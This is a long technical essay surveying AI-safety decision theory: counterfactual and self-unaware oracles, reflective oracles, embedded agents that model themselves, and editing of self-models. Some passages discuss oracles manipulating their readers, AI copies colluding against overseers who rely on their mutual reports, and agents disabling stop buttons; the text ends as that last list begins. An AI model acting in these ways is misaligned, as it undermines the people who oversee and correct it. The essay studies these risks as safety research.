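Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to make an oracle indifferent to the effects of its answers. Before anyone reads an answer, a random device decides whether to erase it. Usually it doesn't, and the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. If the device does erase the answer, nobody sees it, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer for accuracy.

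Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer and S a proper scoring rule. Let I be 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 otherwise. The reward is

I × S(F, o)

The oracle can get a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody will read it. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because its reward is zero whenever it has any. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a counterfactual oracle. In the bank example with the single fixed point, the oracle announces 20% if depositors react to silence as they would to a forecast of 0%.

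They tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, but once investors read this, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The fixed point is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on the erased predictions but not on the ones that people read. Even a perfect counterfactual oracle would underestimate profits in this setup, because publishing its prediction raises each company's profit by 30%.

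Heitzig takes this to be a basic mistake in the question. Someone who asks an oracle for a forecast is going to read it, so a forecast for a world where nobody reads it describes the wrong world. This objection is strong for an investor who wants to know what the company will earn, but weaker for warnings. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. They need to know what will happen if nobody is warned, so that they can prevent it.

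The design also limits what people can ask. An automatic system must be able to score the erased answers, and that system must itself be safe from manipulation. The question "Will this treatment work?" is useful only if someone will test the treatment even when the answer has been erased. The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets no feedback on answers that people read. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets feedback on only 100 of 10,000 answers.

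A second oracle causes another problem. If people respond to an erased answer by asking another oracle the same question, the first oracle will predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that nobody ask the question again after an erasure.

Holtman designs a counterfactual oracle that never has to erase anything in the real world. It acts by displaying text on a screen. In the planning world, people always see a blank screen, and the engine looks for the text that best describes what happens to them. The oracle then displays that text in the real world. This edit works like the one for the stop button, since the planning world leaves out the effects of the oracle's output.

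But L now has to predict how people respond to a blank screen, which they may never have seen. The lookup table could fit the thermostat's log for the same reason, because the log has no data on actions that nobody took. Random erasures would supply the missing data, and Holtman describes them as a kind of exploration. He also suggests using old entries in which the oracle answered a different question, since those answers were as uninformative about the present question as a blank screen would be.

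### Keeping the readers in the prediction

Heitzig would rather keep the effect of the answer and take away the oracle's choice. On his proposal, the oracle reports a set of probabilities, and a fixed rule determines which set. For simple questions, the set is a range that runs from the probability if the oracle stays silent to the fixed point that readers would reach by starting there and updating repeatedly. In the first bank example, the range is 20% to 40%. Any forecast in that range leads to a probability of 30% to 40%, so a reader who settles on one number won't make the report false. (This assumes that people react to a range no more strongly than they would to some number within it.)

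The range can depend heavily on what would happen if the oracle stayed silent. For the bank with three fixed points, if silence leads to a 59% chance of a run, the probabilities drift down and the oracle reports 10% to 59%. If silence leads to a 61% chance, they drift up and it reports 61% to 90%. Heitzig also offers a rule that includes every fixed point, and the designer, not the oracle, has to choose between the two rules. Under the second rule, the range for this bank would have to cover at least 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be much use to a depositor.

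Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, divide the work between an engine, the Scientist AI Predictor, and a separate program, the scaffold. The engine treats a published answer as an intervention, so it can estimate what would happen if the answer were 10%, 60% or 90% without knowing which answer will be published. This is the same replacement that Holtman makes with the decision node, applied to the engine's own output. The scaffold then decides what to publish. If there are several fixed points, it chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect and that favor safer outcomes. In the bank example, it would presumably announce 10%.

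Training must never reward the engine for the consequences of its published answers. Otherwise the engine might learn to give answers that make the world more predictable, like the false forecast of 0% for the bank. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training nonetheless produces a dangerous engine. The bound is reassuring only if dangerous engines are rare to begin with and training doesn't happen to favor them. Bengio and colleagues argue that both conditions hold but don't prove it for any actual system.

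Both proposals require the engine to predict the effects of many possible answers, though people will read only one. Heitzig lists estimating the effects of the unread answers as an open question. A record of published forecasts has the same weakness as the thermostat's log because it shows only what followed the answers someone chose to give.

### An oracle that doesn't know it exists

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes proposed deleting much less, only the label that marks something in the world model as "me". His oracle learns to predict data such as the contents of the internet, and its world model may include any amount of information about computers and AI. If the oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from the news that an AI project uses that computer, but it never concludes that the project is about itself. Byrnes argues that a system can't plan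 to influence people through its outputs if it doesn't know that it produces any.

People would have to question such a system indirectly, because its world model doesn't represent anyone asking it questions. A separate program could search the world model for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer in the next ten years. People would then try the treatment described in that scenario.

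Suppose this works and the newspapers report it. Someone then asks for a scenario in which researchers cure Alzheimer's disease, and the most likely one is that scientists in Mexico ask their famous oracle. To fill in the details, the oracle has to predict its own reply. It can't simulate itself exactly without an infinite regress, so it relies on a rough model. If that model wrongly represents the oracle as manipulative, the real answer may be manipulative too. Byrnes thinks such an error is very unlikely, but he suggests asking instead for a cure found by people with no access to any AI oracle. This resembles the question a counterfactual oracle answers, and it also excludes a second oracle.

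The main objection in the comments is that nobody knows how to build a system like this. One commenter points out that a system that affects the world can often predict it better if it models its own effects. For example, if newspapers print the oracle's answers, a predictor that recognized its own output would be better at predicting tomorrow's paper. Training for accuracy may therefore produce the self-modeling that the design is supposed to exclude.

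Byrnes had given Solomonoff induction as an example of a self-unaware system. This idealized method searches all computable predictors for those that best fit the data. After the exchange he added a correction that the method may select a predictor that models itself. He also withdrew his claim that any program that takes an input, computes deterministically and returns an output is self-unaware. A later post, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, replaced the proposal, and a note at the top of it says he is no longer excited about this direction.

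Another commenter suggests a stricter approach, which is never to give the oracle data that its own answers have influenced. But he doubts that anyone could clean the data well enough. A company he once worked for removed personal information from its customer records to a legally acceptable standard, but later found that it could still narrow down any customer's identity to about three people.

Byrnes would leave the data unchanged. To steer the world, an oracle has to know both what it is doing, such as writing a 0 into a certain register, and what happens as a result. It may learn the consequences from news reports, but Byrnes hopes ordinary software engineering can keep the oracle's internal operations out of its world model.

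The same commenter replies that a program and the computer it runs on are not really separate. He recalls a program that had no information about its rivals but won a competition by using so much memory that they couldn't run on the same machine. Byrnes answers that a program may find such a trick by chance and repeat it because it worked. But he thinks only a system that can foresee the real-world effects of its own operations is seriously dangerous. The commenter disagrees, arguing that evolution has no foresight and still produced human beings.

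## Can the agent keep a full model of itself and still choose?

The proposals so far keep an agent's knowledge of itself from interfering when it compares its options. The opposite approach lets the agent predict itself as it predicts anything else, and requires only that the prediction still be correct after the agent has acted on it. The 40% forecast for the bank met this condition because it was still correct after depositors had read it.

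### Why simulation fails

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with the game Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code.

If each player predicts the other by running its code, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever. Even if they could predict each other perfectly in some other way, no pair of definite choices would be consistent with both predictions. If the first player chooses heads, the second foresees this and chooses tails, but the first foresees that too and chooses tails instead.

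A single program can have the same problem if it predicts its own output and then returns the opposite. Slepnev's halting oracle doesn't solve this, because it can answer questions only about ordinary programs, and a player that consults the oracle isn't one.

Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players randomize. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads with probability one half, and neither can do better by changing strategy. But game theory treats players as special objects that a game's description must list, whereas real players are physical things like rocks or clouds. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted the same solution to work for players that are ordinary parts of their world.

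### Answering questions about programs that use the answers

They do this with a reflective oracle. Like the halting oracle, it is an imaginary device that programs can consult, not a question-answering AI system of the kind discussed in the previous section. The oracle O takes a program M and a probability p, and answers whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may flip coins and may also consult O.

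- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed chance of a yes.

Suppose a program L asks the oracle whether L returns 1 with a probability above one half. L returns 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Then L returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

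- If x is below one half, L returns 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, so x is 1, which is a contradiction.
- If x is above one half, L returns 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, so x is 0, which is also a contradiction.
- If x is exactly one half, L returns 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

So the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, and L does the opposite of the answer, which means L returns 1 half the time. Both answers are correct if yes means "at least one half" and no means "at most one half". In other cases the coin can be biased. If L asks whether its probability of returning 1 is above 30%, the only consistent oracle answers yes 70% of the time, and L returns 1 in the other 30%.

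The oracle thus predicts L correctly without revealing what L will return on a particular run. Although L can contradict any single answer, its probability can't differ from the one the oracle uses.

### Why a consistent oracle exists

One oracle can be right about every program at once, even though many of the programs depend on its answers. The program L shows how the proof works. If the oracle answers yes about L with probability x, L's resulting behavior determines what that probability ought to be. The correct value is 1 when x is below one half, 0 when x is above it, and anything from 0 to 1 when x is exactly one half. The oracle is consistent if x is itself a correct value. On a graph of correct values against x, this happens where the line meets the diagonal. Because any value is allowed at one half, a vertical segment connects the two parts of the line, and the diagonal crosses it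 in the middle. If the oracle could answer only a definite yes or no at one half, the line would jump from 1 to 0 and miss the diagonal.

The general proof does this for all programs and all thresholds together, using two infinite tables. The first lists the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question. The second lists the probability that each program returns 1. Each table determines what the entries in the other should be:

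1. If the second table gives M a probability above p, the first table's entry for the question (M, p) should be 1. If it gives M a probability below p, the entry should be 0. If it gives M exactly p, any entry from 0 to 1 will do.
2. A program's entry in the second table should agree with what its next step leads to. If the next step is a coin flip, the entry is the average for the two states that could follow. If it is a question to the oracle, the first table supplies the weights.

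A pair of tables that already meets these conditions is a fixed point and describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists if the acceptable corrections to any pair of tables have no gaps between them. Randomizing removes the gap between 0 and 1 by allowing every probability in between.

Some programs never return anything. The oracle treats such a program as if it returned 1 with some probability, but the conditions don't determine that probability.

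The proof does not give a method for computing the oracle. For a finite set of questions about programs that consult the oracle a limited number of times, Fallenstein and colleagues show how to find consistent answers by constructing and solving a game. For the full oracle, Wyeth and Hutter cite a later result showing that a program can make successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though an observer may not be able to tell when they have.

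### Choosing with a reflective oracle

An agent can use the oracle to compare its options. It needs a program W that takes an action and returns the resulting outcome, and W may contain other agents that consult the same oracle. With utilities between 0 and 1 and two actions, 0 and 1, the agent writes a small program E that returns 1 with probability

(U(W(1)) − U(W(0)) + 1) / 2

The agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability above one half, which is the case exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no.

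Let action 1 be taking the ten-dollar bill, with utility 1, and action 0 be taking the five, with utility 0.5. E returns 1 with probability 0.75, so the agent takes the ten. Löb's theorem doesn't cause a problem here, because the agent puts each action into W instead of proving what its own program returns.

To consider a hypothetical, this agent changes only its own action, which W takes as an input. It holds everything else fixed, including other agents' predictions of it, so it follows causal decision theory and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even if the predictor consults the same oracle.

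Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when several such agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player asks the oracle which side is better. The only consistent oracle makes each player choose heads half the time, and all the randomness in their play comes from the oracle's answers.

Conversely, every Nash equilibrium has an oracle that leads the agents to play it. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and must both keep left or both keep right. One consistent oracle sends both to the left and another sends both to the right, though the drivers run the same programs in either case. Consistency therefore doesn't determine what the agents do, just as it didn't determine which of three correct forecasts about the bank to publish.

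Demski and Garrabrant value reflective oracles because the oracles let an agent reason about agents in the same way as about anything else. But they object that agents using these oracles need unlimited processing power, and so already know everything that follows from their beliefs. An agent that is still working out what its own program does lacks that knowledge. Wyeth and Hutter call the assumption of unlimited processing power a serious limitation, and add that it leaves unclear how an agent with such power would treat improvements to itself.

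### An agent that learns which universe it is in

The agent above starts with the program W, so it has nothing to learn about how its world works. AIXI learns about its world but can't consider environments that contain AIXI. Reflective oracles help here too, because a learning agent that consults one can consider environments that contain the agent itself.

Such an agent can also learn about itself. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its future actions from its past ones and plans only one step ahead. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct versions of this agent, and compares them to people, who make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow. But Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it learns nothing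 from its own action about what a twin will do.

Meulemans and colleagues combine the two sets of beliefs in their framework, Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence. Their agent's hypotheses are about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. A universe assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as to its observations. The agent averages over the universes, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is, to get a predictor ρ with two parts:

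- ρ(a | h), the self-model, is the probability that the agent takes action a after the history h.
- ρ(e | h, a), the environment model, is the probability that it then observes e.

The agent updates its weights on its own actions as well as its observations. Taking an action therefore gives it evidence about which universe it is in, and so about how similar agents behave.

To choose, the agent finds the policy with the highest expected reward according to the environment model. This replaces the self-model with a free policy, so the agent ignores its self-model when planning, much as Holtman's planner does. The environment model still conditions on the action a, which preserves the connection between the action and the rest of the universe and makes the agent an evidential decision theorist. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential decision theory because it allows more cooperation than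 causal decision theory does and because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities. They set functional decision theory aside because they consider it hard to formalize for sequences of decisions.

A version of the agent that needs less computation does use its self-model. For each possible next action, it assumes it will then behave as the self-model predicts. As the self-model learns from these choices, the agent in effect looks further ahead. A proof that this leads to optimal planning requires an extra condition, and Meulemans and colleagues show that the standard universal prior doesn't meet it. Agents that explicitly plan further ahead as time passes don't need the condition.

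### When twins learn to cooperate

An agent of this kind can come to cooperate with a twin even if no one tells it that the other player is its twin. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

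Let c be an agent's probability that the other player is a copy. With a copy, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. With an independent player, defecting yields 1 more whatever the other does. The advantage of cooperating is therefore

c × 1 − (1 − c) × 1 = 2c − 1

and the agent cooperates once c exceeds one half.

Suppose that c starts at 10%, and that a policy drawn from the agent's prior has probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of defecting throughout the first one, two, three and four rounds against an opponent who also defects. Both agents begin by defecting. The probability of three rounds of mutual defection is 1/8 if the agents are copies, because only one policy has to fit, and 1/64 if they are independent, because two policies have to fit. The odds that they are copies therefore rise from 1:9 to 8:9, or about 47%. After the fourth round the odds are 16:9, or 64%, so both agents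 cooperate from the fifth round on.

Thus each round of mutual defection is evidence that the players are alike, and enough rounds give them a reason to stop defecting. But if too many policies in the prior always defect, c stops rising before it reaches one half, and the players defect forever.

The framework also measures how closely an agent links itself to its environment. If w is the prior, π the agent's policy and ν its environment, the degree of functional similarity is

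log₂ [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

Suppose an agent thinks that it and its twin are either both cooperators or both defectors, with equal probability. Each of these universes has probability 1/2, while the separate probabilities of the agent and the twin multiply to 1/4. The similarity is the log of their ratio, log₂ 2, or one bit. If the agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are independent, the similarity is zero everywhere, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent behaves like an ordinary agent that leaves itself out of its model.

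They acknowledge that this quantity measures any link in the prior, including links unrelated to similar programs. The parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats would also raise the quantity, so an agent unsure whether it is infected might refuse to stroke a kitten.

### Including oneself among the hypotheses

To learn to predict its universe, the agent must give the true universe some probability from the start, a condition called a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues show that its predictions then converge on the truth, even if other agents are learning at the same time. But the true universe contains the agent, whose behavior depends on which hypotheses it considers. If two agents each add the other's policy to their list of hypotheses, their best responses change, and the new policies may not be on either list.

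Wyeth and Hutter studied an agent that predicts its actions and observations together, using the hypotheses of standard universal induction. Its own policy is too hard to compute to be part of any of these hypotheses, so the agent can fail to learn from some sequences of actions and observations.

Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem with reflective oracles and also with their own reflective universal inductor, a predictor that averages over programs that can consult an oracle about the predictor itself. The oracle reports whether the predictor gives the next bit a probability above p, and it may again randomize at exactly p. They prove that such a predictor exists and that its predictions converge on the truth in every universe these programs can generate, including universes that contain agents that use it.

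The two devices have different limitations. A reflective oracle may assign arbitrary probabilities to programs that never halt. The inductor leaves those programs out, but every agent that uses it must start from the same prior and can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per step, so the agent can't plan over an unlimited future. There may also be several consistent inductors for one prior.

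### What would have happened otherwise?

An agent that predicts itself accurately eventually becomes certain of what it will do, which brings back the zero-over-zero problem. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem before that point by requiring the agent to give every history some positive probability. For the case of full certainty, they define the missing values as limits taken as the agent approaches certainty.

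Suppose the twins both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, the other twin always defects if the agent does, so cooperating is best. But we could also approach certain cooperation by giving probability ε to the case where the agent defects and the other twin cooperates. The agent would then expect a payoff of 3 from defecting, and would defect. The limit alone doesn't determine which approach is right.

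Meulemans and colleagues therefore define their main equilibrium concept, the embedded equilibrium, relative to a distribution that everyone knows and that describes how the agents' policies depend on one another. Nature or a designer supplies this distribution. Functional decision theory similarly requires someone to give Fiona the graph.

Without such a distribution, the agents converge only on a weaker equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. This guarantees little when agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policies can then form such an equilibrium, given suitable beliefs about actions that nobody takes.

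For example, an agent that cares only about the current round may think that if it takes the ten-dollar bill, there is a 60% chance that it will get nothing. It therefore values the ten at $4 and takes the five-dollar bill every time. Its predictions about its own behavior and payoff all come true, but it never learns what the ten is worth. An agent that cares about later rounds has a reason to try the ten once, unless it expects that to be a disaster. So an agent with a consistent self-model still needs to explore.

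### Does the prior depend on the programming language?

The universal version of the agent weights each universe by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and every extra bit halves the weight. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this prior favors universes with similar agents, because describing one program and using it twice takes about half as much text as describing two. But a program's length depends on the language, or reference machine, it is written in. They acknowledge that anything they define with this prior may depend on the choice of language.

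Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, makes this his main criticism of the framework. In his rival theory, a learner prefers the rule that remains compatible with the most possible futures over the one with the shortest description. In his simulations, the two preferences led to different rules in about 31% of tasks. When he made some unseen constraints more likely than others, on average his rule fell 0.2 bits short of the best odds of generalizing and the shortest rule fell 7.3 bits short, where each bit is a factor of two.

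These were toy worlds with 32 to 64 states, and Bennett did not test the agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe. He says his own measure doesn't depend on the encoding, but it counts statements in a language built from a chosen vocabulary, so it isn't obvious that he has avoided the problem. Bennett also credits the framework with a coherent account of how agents can predict one another, and suggests combining the two theories.

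His criticism matters for what the agents do, but not for whether their predictions converge, which requires only that the true universe have some weight. Suppose that in the example of the twins, policies that always defect make up 1/32 of the prior. With c starting at 10%, the twins still cooperate from the fifth round. Suppose instead that another reference machine needs five more bits to describe a universe with two copies. The starting odds on a copy fall by a factor of 32, from 1:9 to 1:288. However long the twins play, c never rises above 10%, and they never cooperate. Both pairs end up predicting their own play correctly, but the pair that cooperates earns 2 per round and the pair that defects earns 1.

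## Should the editing be done by the agent or by a separate engine?

An agent can set aside its self-model in two ways. It can edit what it knows, as Leong proposes in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, or it can plan with a world model that a separate engine has already edited, as Holtman's agents do. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two, so comparing them means drawing on designs proposed for other purposes.

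The engine counts as separate if the part of the agent that chooses works only with the model the engine supplies, even if both run on the same machine.

### Who draws the graph?

In functional decision theory, the agent does part of the editing. Yudkowsky and Soares give their agent, Fiona, a graph that shows what depends on her decision function. Whoever draws the graph has therefore already found the self-referential content, and Fiona only has to replace it by setting the function's output to each option in turn.

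This gives the person who draws the graph a lot of influence. If he leaves out the arrow from Fiona's function to the prediction, she takes both boxes, even though she has followed functional decision theory exactly.

Two people can also draw different graphs of the same facts. MacDermott and colleagues consider twins who run the same source code, which a compiler turns into a program on each machine. To suppose that one twin has a different policy, we could change what the compiler produces on her machine only. The other twin's choice then stays fixed, so the first twin should defect. Or we could change how the code compiles on both machines. Both choices then change, so she should cooperate.

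### Three edits to Newcomb's problem

Suppose that an agent faces Newcomb's problem and also reads a line of text: "you will take one box".

Such a line is hard to write because the agent's response can make it false. If an agent always does the opposite of what it reads, any forecast it reads will be false. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a graph of this situation contains a loop, because the forecast and the decision depend on each other. They avoid the loop by making the forecast depend on the agent's decision rule instead of its decision. We therefore assume that the line's writer and the predictor both worked out what the agent would do on reading that exact line.

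The agent's world model now describes the agent in three places: its own act, the predictor's model of it, and the line.

The mildest edit is for the agent to ignore the line and change nothing else. Eve needs this edit because she can't evaluate an act that she is certain she won't take, but Carl and Fiona don't. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine telling Carl and Fiona that they only ever take a $100 bill over a $1 bill when a cosmic ray has hit them. Both agents dismiss the warning and take the $100, which shows that the warning was false. Without the line, all three agents face the ordinary problem and give their usual answers.

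An engine could instead delete every model of the agent, including the predictor's. Box B stays in the world model with some probability p of being full, but nothing connects it to the agent's choice. Taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Carl, Eve and Fiona all take both boxes, because their three theories agree when an act is correlated only with its own effects.

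Suppose the engine starts with p = 0.99 because the predictor has mostly met one-boxers. It recommends taking both boxes and forecasts winnings of $991,000. But the real predictor still has her model of the agent, so she foresees the choice, and the agent wins $11,000 on average. After enough games, the engine lowers p to 0.01. It now values one box at $10,000 and both boxes at $11,000. It still recommends both boxes, and its forecast is now exactly right, so checking the engine's accuracy would no longer reveal a problem.

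The engine could also replace every model of the agent with the same free variable, x. The agent's act is then x, the predictor's model of the agent returns x, and the line reads "you will take x". The agent expects $990,000 if x is "one box" and $11,000 if x is "two boxes", which are Fiona's original values. All three agents take one box, since x is the only thing they can set.

The models have to share one variable. If the engine used x for the act and y for the prediction, it would set x to "two boxes" and y to "one box" and forecast $991,000. An agent can't carry out this plan, because it can't choose the prediction separately from the act.

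| Edit | Carl | Eve | Fiona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores the line | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| An engine deletes every model of the agent | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| An engine replaces every model with one variable | One box | One box | One box |

Once an engine has deleted or replaced the predictor's model, the agent's own decision theory makes no difference to its choice. An engine can therefore make a poor decision theory look good. In the termite case, Eve pays $1,000 for nothing, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the only way to stop her is to make her certain that she won't pay. They cite James Joyce's point that the result is no credit to evidential decision theory, because someone else has to identify the best act and then indoctrinate the agent. Similarly, Carl takes one box when he receives a model with a shared variable, but only because the engine's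 designer decided that the prediction should vary with his choice.

### Could the agent make the same edits?

The agent could make either of the engine's edits itself. Carl already gets the deleting engine's answer by holding the prediction fixed, and Fiona's own rule uses a shared variable. In *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, the agent makes another kind of replacement by reasoning about a counterfactual version of itself instead of its actual self.

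The closest published work compares different edits, rather than comparing an agent with a separate engine. Spohn's answer to Newcomb's problem depends on whether removing the decision from the model leaves a link from the act to the prediction, and the model belongs to the agent either way. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish six decision theories by how they calculate expected utility and whether they take the agent's observations as given. None of these differences depends on which component does the calculation.

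If an agent and an engine make the same edit to the same model, they get the same numbers. But it may be easier for one of them to make the right edit or keep it in place.

### What deletion costs when others are predicting

Deleting the predictor's model costs the agent $979,000 in Newcomb's problem, and the loss can be just as large in less artificial cases. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a problem from Derek Parfit in which an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers it a ride to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

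Suppose the agent's engine has deleted the driver's model of the agent. When the agent reaches the city, paying costs $1,000 and brings it nothing, so the engine will recommend not paying. The agent therefore can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves it behind. If she is also wrong about honest agents 1% of the time, the expected losses are

- for an agent that would not pay, 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
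- for an agent that would pay, 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

A shared variable would save the agent, but Holtman's planner couldn't easily use one here. Each of its planning worlds starts from the current state, and by the time the agent is in the city, the driver has already judged it. The engine would have to start its model before the driver judged the agent.

Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could face a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. Each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other side gets 0. If the programmers make whichever move they expect from the system, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the system, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. An engine that has deleted the programmers' knowledge of the system from its model treats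 their move as fixed, so defecting looks better by 1 whichever move they make.

A designer may sometimes want this result. MacDermott and colleagues mention proposals to control AI systems by having several of them police one another, which work only if the systems don't cooperate against the people in charge. Suppose two copies of a system can each report the other's misconduct or keep quiet, with the same payoffs as above. With a shared variable, both keep quiet and get 2. If an engine has deleted each copy's connection to the other, both report and get 1, which is worse for them but better for the people who rely on their reports.

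### Finding the models of the agent

An agent or a separate engine must find the models of the agent before it can edit them. The agent may have an advantage here if it is already good at predicting others. *Addressing decision theory's simulation problem* suggests that agents could represent themselves and their copies as if they were other agents. People seem to do something like this when they set an alarm by guessing how sleepy they will be in the morning. The essay concedes that it doesn't explain how an agent comes to treat something as external. An agent that treats its copy as another agent may also forget that the two choose alike.

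An engine with enough data may not need to find the copies, because it could record how agents with different decision rules fare in the same problem. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000, regardless of how the predictor makes her predictions. A theory that MacDermott and colleagues call updateless evidential decision theory relies on this kind of comparison. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, though the two theories seem to give different answers to problems like the smoking lesion. A single agent could use such records too, but an engine that serves many agents is more likely to have them.

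The agent has an advantage in knowing what to keep. Spohn gives the example of someone who has lost his glasses. The fastest policy is to look in the office if they are in the office and in the fridge if they are in the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where they are. An engine that has deleted everything about the agent, including what the agent can observe, might recommend a policy like this. An agent that does its own planning at least has access to its observations.

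The edit may also have to keep some facts about the agent's hardware. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that might overheat and that needs more computation for some actions than for others. If the world model represents the action as a single variable and leaves out the circuits that produce it, the model may not predict that choosing a certain action will damage the machine. The hardware is also hard to locate if the agent has spread itself over several computers, because it is unclear which events count as its action. Both an agent and a separate engine would face this problem.

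### Does the editor have to model itself?

To predict an agent's choice, a predictor also has to predict the agent's engine, because the engine affects the choice. Her model of the agent therefore contains a model of the engine. If the engine computed her prediction by running her model, it would reach a copy of itself running the same model, and it would never finish.

Demski and Garrabrant note that dualistic agents have to be larger than their environments and usually don't model reasoning about themselves. An engine can work this way if nothing in the environment predicts it. For example, an engine that controls a heater can leave itself out of its model because the room responds only to the heater. Once something predicts the engine, the models of the engine have to be edited too. A second engine could edit them, but then a good predictor would have to model the second engine as well.

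An agent that edits its own world model has a slightly simpler task, because it has only one program to describe and can refer to that program by quining. It would still get stuck in a loop if it ran the program.

A shared variable solves the problem whether the agent or a separate engine does the editing. The variable stands for the combined output of the agent and its engine, so nobody has to look inside the predictor's model to see how she reached her prediction. Because the variable includes the engine's effect, it can be wrong if the copies have different engines. If someone installs an engine in only one twin, the twins no longer run the same program, and their choices may differ.

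Soares and Fallenstein argue that if someone can rewrite one of two copies after the copying but before it acts, causal decision theory correctly recommends making that copy defect, because the rewriting doesn't change the other copy. But someone writing the program that both copies will run should make it cooperate. So the best edit for an engine to make depends partly on whether its designer is changing one copy or all of them.

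### The recommendation as a prediction

An agent can regain self-knowledge after an edit. One that ignores the line "you will take one box" may still have its own source code. A planner that never uses a self-model may still learn the agent's habits from its record, as happened with the thermostat's log.

The engine's answer can also return the information to the agent. If an agent always follows its engine, it can infer from a recommendation to take one box that it will do so, just as it could from the line. If Carl checked this recommendation against his own graph, he would infer that box B was probably full and take both boxes. The predictor would foresee this and leave box B empty.

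An engine with a shared variable therefore helps Carl only if he carries out its recommendation without comparing the options again. Holtman's agents do this by definition, since their real policy copies the best policy from the planning world. But copying leaves almost nothing to do for the part that is supposed to choose.

The best argument for editing inside the agent is that the agent can replace self-referential content each time it compares its options, so it doesn't matter how often the content comes back. Fiona, for example, doesn't have to be protected from the recommendation, because her rule overrides any belief about her own choice when she makes the comparison.

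Some recent designs let information flow in both directions. In *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), an AI agent proposes reasoning and an action, and a separate model predicts whether the proposal will help with the task and can rewrite both parts before the agent acts. The rewriting is meant to improve the agent's work, not to remove self-reference. But the rewritten reasoning becomes part of the agent's history, so an agent that tried to learn about itself from that history would be learning partly about the model that edited it.

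### Would the agent keep the arrangement?

An agent that can change its own program may decide to change how it edits its world model. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent following causal decision theory would choose to replace it. Suppose Carl, who follows the theory, learns that he will face Newcomb's problem next week, and the predictor has not yet examined him. Rewriting himself to take one box would change her prediction and raise his expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. By his own theory, he should make that change but keep the old theory for any problem in which the predictor has already examined him. Some causal decision theorists accept this inconsistency as rational.

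An agent whose engine has deleted the predictor's model has no such reason to change. In its world model, the predictor doesn't respond to the agent's program, so rewriting the program appears to gain it nothing. Deletion is therefore more stable than Carl's theory, but only because the agent can't see what it loses from the deletion. The agent with a shared variable also has no reason to change, because it already wins $990,000.

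An agent would sometimes even pay for an editor of its inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares say that in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, Eve would pay to wear a blindfold, because seeing a full box B leads her to take both boxes. Fiona would not pay, because seeing the box doesn't make her choose worse.

For Holtman, it is an advantage that an agent can't see what its safety mechanisms cost it. Although his agent has no direct incentive to disable its stop button, he lists three ways in which it might do so anyway:

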